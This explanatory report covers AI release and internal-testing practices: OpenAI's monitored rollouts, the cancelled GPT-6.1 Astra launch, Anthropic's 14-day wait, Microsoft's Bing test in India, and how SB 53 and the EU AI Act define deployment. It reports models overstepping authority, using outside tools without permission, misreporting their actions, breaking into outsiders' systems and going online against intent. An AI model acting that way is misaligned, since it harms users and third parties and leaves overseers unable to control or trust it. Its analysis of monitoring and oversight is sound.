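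OpenAI did not say how many situations it re-ran or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. A small set would leave a lot of doubt. For example, if the safeguards had caught 20 out of 20 serious actions, they could still miss up to 14% of such actions in general, at 95% confidence. The model may also have behaved differently in the re-runs, because its behaviour is partly random and engineers could not reconstruct every situation exactly. OpenAI also already knew about these incidents, and had probably used some of them to design the safeguards. The weeks of real use are better evidence about new situations, although OpenAI presumably relied on the same monitor to notice any problems.

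OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, since test conditions never quite match real use. It therefore wants to combine testing with limited, monitored use that it can pause or roll back. The episode supports this view, though the view is also convenient for a company that wants to start using its models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. In August 2026 it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run paused under the new rules, and it announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

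OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior. It had planned to release the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, but announced on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, that it would not (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at telling users what it had done.

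The model had improved in one respect. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and getting it to persist when it "hits friction".

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room for Tuesday, and every room is taken. A lazy agent reports that it couldn't do it. A better one looks for a free room on Wednesday and asks whether that would work. An agent that exceeds its authority cancels a colleague's booking, and may then misreport this by telling the user that a room was available.

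The user in the last case would probably be pleased, so an A/B test that measured finished tasks or thumbs-up ratings could have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results were good. Nobody outside the company knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra had good A/B results, but OpenAI cancelled a release because of the model's behaviour.

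It's hard to say how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both results can be true, because a model can become more careful with office work and less careful in a security exercise. No single score can therefore show how well a model stays within scope, so it matters which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed and by how much.

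### What outside experts said

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. His comments appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

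Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the problem behind the failures. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so it will need evidence from tests it did not use in training. The warning also applies to the long-running model, which OpenAI improved partly with evaluations it built from known incidents.

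Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He acknowledged that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also worried about groups of agents, whose behaviour researchers can't always predict by testing each agent alone. A company could test one copy of a model thoroughly and still be surprised by what happens when its staff run a hundred copies together.

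Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed by talk of slowing down and wanted governments to set enforceable rules. He and Barez both thought OpenAI had made a good decision, but neither wanted the public to depend on the company making the same choice again.

### What staff use can reveal

A canary deployment may last only minutes or hours, so it will end before an agent finishes a task that takes several days. Running many short sessions makes up for this only if the risk of failure is the same in every hour. In that case, if a model breaks an instruction about once in every 100 hours of work, the chance of seeing this is 1% in a one-hour session and 39% in either one 50-hour session or 50 one-hour sessions, which a busy service could collect almost immediately. But OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well as tasks grew longer. If most failures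 occur after the twentieth hour, one-hour sessions will miss them, however many are run.

Staff can also explain what they had authorised. An agent that exceeds its authority usually causes no error message, and an engineer may not know from the record of its actions whether the user wanted them. Employees can let colleagues read the whole session. Privacy rules often make it harder to read a customer's, as Anthropic found when it investigated its faults in 2025. OpenAI could rebuild the situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved because they had occurred on its own systems, but it would seldom have a copy of everything on a customer's computer.

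Staff are a poor substitute for customers in other ways. An AI researcher who supervises an experimental agent all day is likely to notice an odd action that someone using the same agent to sort email would miss. The researcher also probably won't give the agent the vague or contradictory instructions that a beginner might.

### The risks of testing inside a company

A canary release limits the harm from a faulty chatbot because each bad answer affects only the person who receives it. This reasoning doesn't work for an agent that can run programs and use a network, since one session can damage systems that many people share. At an AI company, those systems may include the ones that train and monitor its models, and staff may use the agent before engineers have finished its safeguards.

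KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which models broke into other organisations' systems. The following cases happened during tests rather than in employees' daily work, but in each one a company's precautions failed to stop a model from affecting outsiders.

| Date of disclosure | Developer | Whose systems the model entered |
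|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations, which Anthropic did not name |
| 5 August | Meta | One company |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies, in May |

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its cases four months after they happened, following an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders may therefore hear about harm from an internal test much later than about a fault in a public product, which users can report themselves.

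Fast detection is not enough if people respond slowly. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, still in training, got onto the internet although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. According to Mint, a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models while it added precautions. A monitor that could stop the run automatically would have avoided most of that delay, but each false alarm would interrupt expensive work.

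Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it gave to users. A higher bar for public release is sensible for a chatbot, since far more people will see a public model's answers. It is less reassuring for agents because, as ITPro pointed out, OpenAI's known incidents have come largely from internal evaluations rather than customers' use. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, so some of the risk may remain despite the cancelled release.

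### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Using a new model internally to develop the next one carries a further risk. A fault in the first model could affect the second before anyone notices it, and each generation could help produce its successor faster. As a remedy, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the industry should slow down enough to develop AI safely, though he still opposed a full pause (Amodei, 2026).

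As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, staff can still use it for work on safety, security and alignment (making a model act as people intend). The rollout is staged by purpose, so the same employee may use the model for one project but not another.

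Two weeks of restricted use could reveal much more than the 24-hour review that Anthropic held before giving staff access to Mythos. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 interactions and staff have 20,000 interactions with it a day. The chance of at least one failure is 18% on the first day and 94% over two weeks. The two weeks would be less useful for finding failures in tasks that take weeks to complete.

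Amodei recommended that the law require the industry to wait longer, 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei wrote that such delays were costly, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

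Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement would run through six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, but the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, researchers get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in 9.3 days with the new one, so each wait delays progress by less than five days.

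Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, were more positive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the group estimated delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland also saw some value in practising the method while the stakes are lower.

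*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog techtrenches.dev, objects that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping to the rule. The company also decides which projects count as safety work and which as capabilities research. Some could be both, since training a model to remember instructions for longer makes it safer and more useful.

Independent evaluators inside the company could check whether Anthropic had kept to the 14 days if they could see which projects had used the new model and when. In October Anthropic agreed to outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Records of which projects used the model would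 also show what Anthropic was researching.

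## When a test on users counts as a release

A rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait works only if everyone agrees on which uses of a model it covers. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a rule about reviewing new models in 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on people in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. Legislators in California and the European Union have since defined a release, but it's not always clear how their definitions apply to a small test or an accidental exposure.

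### The Bing test in India

Microsoft was testing a new Bing chatbot on the public in November 2022, about three months before it announced the product, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. One user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed", Semafor reported, and another wanted Microsoft to remove or fix it. A customer service agent replied by asking whether the post was about Bing.

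In June 2024, Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft's test of Bing in India may have broken a safety procedure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told him that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft started the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to check new models for major risks before the public got them. The board later learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely and, according to Kokotajlo, did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

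Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a review. Shaw retracted the denial after the article was published. "After more research", he said, Microsoft had found that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the future GPT-4, "flight" being Microsoft's term for an experiment on some of its users. The board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. A copy of the article in the NZ Herald still has only the denial.

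Microsoft has confirmed which model it used and that nobody on the board reviewed it first. Shaw did not say how many people were in the flight or when the approval came. The chatbot that insulted the forum user may have used a different model, since the flight only mixed in some results from the early GPT-4.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Sam Altman did not mention it at a meeting of OpenAI's board, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. The following month, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she thought the model itself had not been very risky, but that OpenAI needed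 to set "strong precedents" for more powerful ones.

### What an approval rule has to cover

In its account of the board, Microsoft wrote that the companies reviewed models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and gave GPT-4 as an example. Whether the Indian test broke this rule depends on what "first release" means. An engineer could honestly consider a small flight preparation for a release, even though the chatbot had already been released as far as the woman on the forum was concerned.

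A clearer rule would require approval before anyone outside the two companies reads an answer from the model. A flight on a hundred people would then need approval, but a shadow run would not, because no user sees the new model's answers. The rule would also have to cover unfinished versions, because Microsoft tested "an early version of the model which eventually became GPT-4", and a rule written for a finished product called GPT-4 might not have applied to it.

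When one company builds the model and the other runs the test, the two would also have to agree on who asks for approval and what happens if nobody does. Approval given after a test has started may be fine for the rest of the test, but it can't protect the people who have already taken part.

The drawback of a strict rule is that it would require many reviews. A developer may test a handful of candidates on users before each update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and a full safety review of each could take longer than the tests. One compromise would be to require a full review before outsiders first use a new, more capable model, and a short check for later versions. Developers would have to write down in advance which changes are small enough for the short check.

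### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers seldom publish how many operations they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a particular model.

AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" so that the third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require the model to be on sale. Its one exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer can therefore let an outside safety laboratory evaluate an unreleased model without deploying it.

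By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, among other things. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. The law doesn't set a test for "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides.

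Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff doesn't count. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

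- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

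Only the last of these can apply before harm occurs. This fits the law's modest aims. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047, an earlier proposal the governor had vetoed.

### The EU AI Act

The European law uses "placing on the market" instead of "deploy". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's copy, defines this as first making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether free or paid. As in California, there is no minimum number of users.

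The Commission has published guidelines on what this means for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists the guidelines' examples of how a model can first become available, such as through an API, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to decide which customers' accounts to suspend might therefore count, but using one only to help researchers write code probably would not.

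A developer placing a general-purpose model on the EU market must have technical documentation ready for the authorities and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models have further duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

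The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but Article 2 excludes "testing in real world conditions" from this exemption. The phrase refers only to temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, partly to verify that it complies with the Act. Such a test doesn't count as placing the system on the market if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60.

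Article 57 of the EU's AI Act covers regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises tests under an agreed plan for a limited time. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains that Article 60 allows tests outside a sandbox, but only for listed high-risk systems, in areas such as biometrics, education and employment. *Article 61* requires participants in an Article 60 test to give informed consent beforehand. A later amendment, *Art. 60a AI Act*, lets EU countries allow similar tests of AI in certain regulated products.

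A company that wants to screen job applicants with an experimental system can use Article 60, but must get their consent. These rules weren't written with routine chatbot updates in mind, and a company that sends 1% of its chatbot traffic to a new general-purpose model usually can't use Article 60. It therefore doesn't need consent under Article 61, but it also can't cite Article 60 to argue that the model isn't on the market yet.

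### A canary, an access leak and a name leak

The table applies both laws to three situations, assuming the model is large enough for the laws to cover it and some users are in the EU.

| Situation | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% canary of a new model on paying customers | Probably deployment, but the exception for evaluation is unsettled | Probably placing on the market, unless the new version counts as an existing model |
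| A two-hour access leak | Unsettled whether a mistake counts as deployment; no incident report unless it leads to one of the four listed events | Unsettled whether a mistake counts as supply; an incident report only if serious harm follows |
| A name leak | Not deployment and not an incident | Not placing on the market and not an incident |

A canary fits California's definition of deployment because the customers in it are third parties using the model. In April 2025, a canary of one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users would have included about 5 million people.

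The developer could reply that it runs a canary to evaluate the model, and that SB 53 makes an exception for evaluation. The law doesn't specify whose purpose matters. The developer wants to know whether the model works, but the customer is paying for an answer and may not know about the test. If the developer's purpose were enough, it could describe nearly every staged rollout as an evaluation and publish its report only at the end. The exception seems to fit an outside laboratory much better than a paying customer, but no court has settled the question.

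Whether a test counts as a release could affect when a developer must publish its transparency report. Some developers reportedly got answers from GPT-5.6 in early May 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI announced it. If that is true and OpenAI deliberately gave them access for ordinary use, the transparency report would have been due in May, and publishing it would have ended any secrecy about the model. Invited access raises the same question. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which looks like ordinary use, and Anthropic published a system card for the model even though it wasn't for the public.

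A canary of an entirely new model probably places the model on the market when it receives its first request from an EU customer. A company could avoid this by excluding EU customers from the canary. It could also argue that the test is still development work, and that it isn't "testing in real world conditions" because its engineers are looking for crashes, not checking compliance with the Act. A weakness of this argument is that the development exemption ends when the model is placed on the market, and under the Act, supplying it to paying customers does that.

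The answer may be different for an update, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same one from its first large training run through all its later development and use. If the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 came from the same original training run as the GPT-4o already on the market, it would probably have counted as the same model. Testing it on 1% of users would then not have been a new placement on the market, even though its behaviour had changed enough for OpenAI to withdraw it.

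OpenAI's servers made o1 available to outsiders in 2024 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, apparently by mistake. Neither law states whether making a model available has to be deliberate. "Make available" and "supply" both suggest a decision, and the Commission's examples are all things that companies do on purpose. A practical reason to exclude accidents is that no company can publish a report in time for one it doesn't expect. But if accidents never count, a company that leaves a model exposed for weeks could have fewer duties than one that openly gives ten customers access.

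The incident rules are clearer. People who send requests to a leaked model never receive its weights, so California's first category of incident doesn't apply to them, even if someone gets hurt. The other categories would apply only in cases such as the leaked model causing a catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, the outsiders' use of Claude Mythos in April 2026 would not have required a report, although they had gained access to one of the most restricted AI programmes in the world.

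Europe has a lower threshold for reporting. A "serious incident" there includes an AI malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to one person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A leak that lets people test a model on web pages and photographs still does not qualify. But developers of the most capable models must protect them adequately against theft and misuse, so regulators could ask about a leak's cause even if the company had no duty to report it.

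Seeing "gpt-5.4" in an error message doesn't let anyone use the model, so neither law treats the leak as a release. But the name may be a sign of a live test that does count as one. The same message also appeared to name a test group, and if that group included customers, the question about canaries applied to the test.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The first public dispute over the law was about a model that OpenAI had certainly released. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required.

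OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, although it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring such a model to have extra safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the launch.

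OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy but had no definitive way to measure it, so the company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

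The Midas Project doubted that those tests could settle the matter, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had ranked first in benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence in either case, but it assumed that the model was dangerous enough to need the cybersecurity safeguards and not autonomous enough to need the others. These assumptions could be consistent, since the indirect tests may have given different results for the two risks. But they show how much a company can decide for itself when the law requires it to follow a framework that it wrote.

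SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the clarification in the system card only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to change. If it altered the meaning, OpenAI arguably released the model under a rule while rewriting it. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would enforce the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

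The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards at release, so when those safeguards had to be ready would depend on what "deploy" means. If a canary test counts as deployment, a developer can't wait until the full launch to switch them on.

### Testing people without telling them

Even a lawful test may treat its participants unfairly. In March 2023 Microsoft told people who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks that they had been using an early version of GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). They had known they were previewing a new product, but not which model they were trying. The people in India seem to have known less, and even the agent on Microsoft's forum didn't appear to know about the test. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 commentary from NYU's Stern School of Business, objected to testing such systems "in the wild" and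 called for more systematic regulation.

A company could mention experiments in its terms of service, but a general sentence there would give users little notice. Few people read the terms, and those who did would learn only that the company sometimes runs tests. Someone asking about a medical problem might want to know that the answer comes from an unfinished model. By comparison, Article 61 of the EU Act requires that people be told the nature and aims of a test before they agree to take part.

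The usual reply is that testing on a small group protects all other users from a faulty model. People in the test group are hardly worse off, because without the test they would have received the same faulty model on launch day.

This is a good argument for a canary of a finished model, but it is weaker for an experiment with several candidates, because the company will never release most of them. A person who gets a rejected candidate runs a risk they would have avoided without the test. The reply also assumes that somebody acts on the results. People in India complained about a hostile chatbot in late 2022, but users in the United States met the same kind of hostility the following February, so that test did little to protect them.

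A canary that looks for crashes can protect other users without secrecy, because a server fails just as often when the user knows about the test. An A/B test of preferences is different, because people may rate a model differently if they know it is new. Medical researchers deal with this by telling patients they are in a trial but not whether they have received the drug or the placebo. An AI company could likewise display a notice that a conversation may be part of a test, without naming the model.

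It could also let people opt out, which might not distort the results, though asking for volunteers would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of users are enthusiasts who get a bad answer from a new model 5% of the time, and that the other 90% bring it harder problems and get a bad answer 8% of the time. The true average is 7.7%. If only the enthusiasts volunteered, the test would measure 5%. If one user in ten opted out, all of them from the larger group, the test would still measure about 7.7%. The distortion would be larger if many more people opted out or if those who did had unusual problems.
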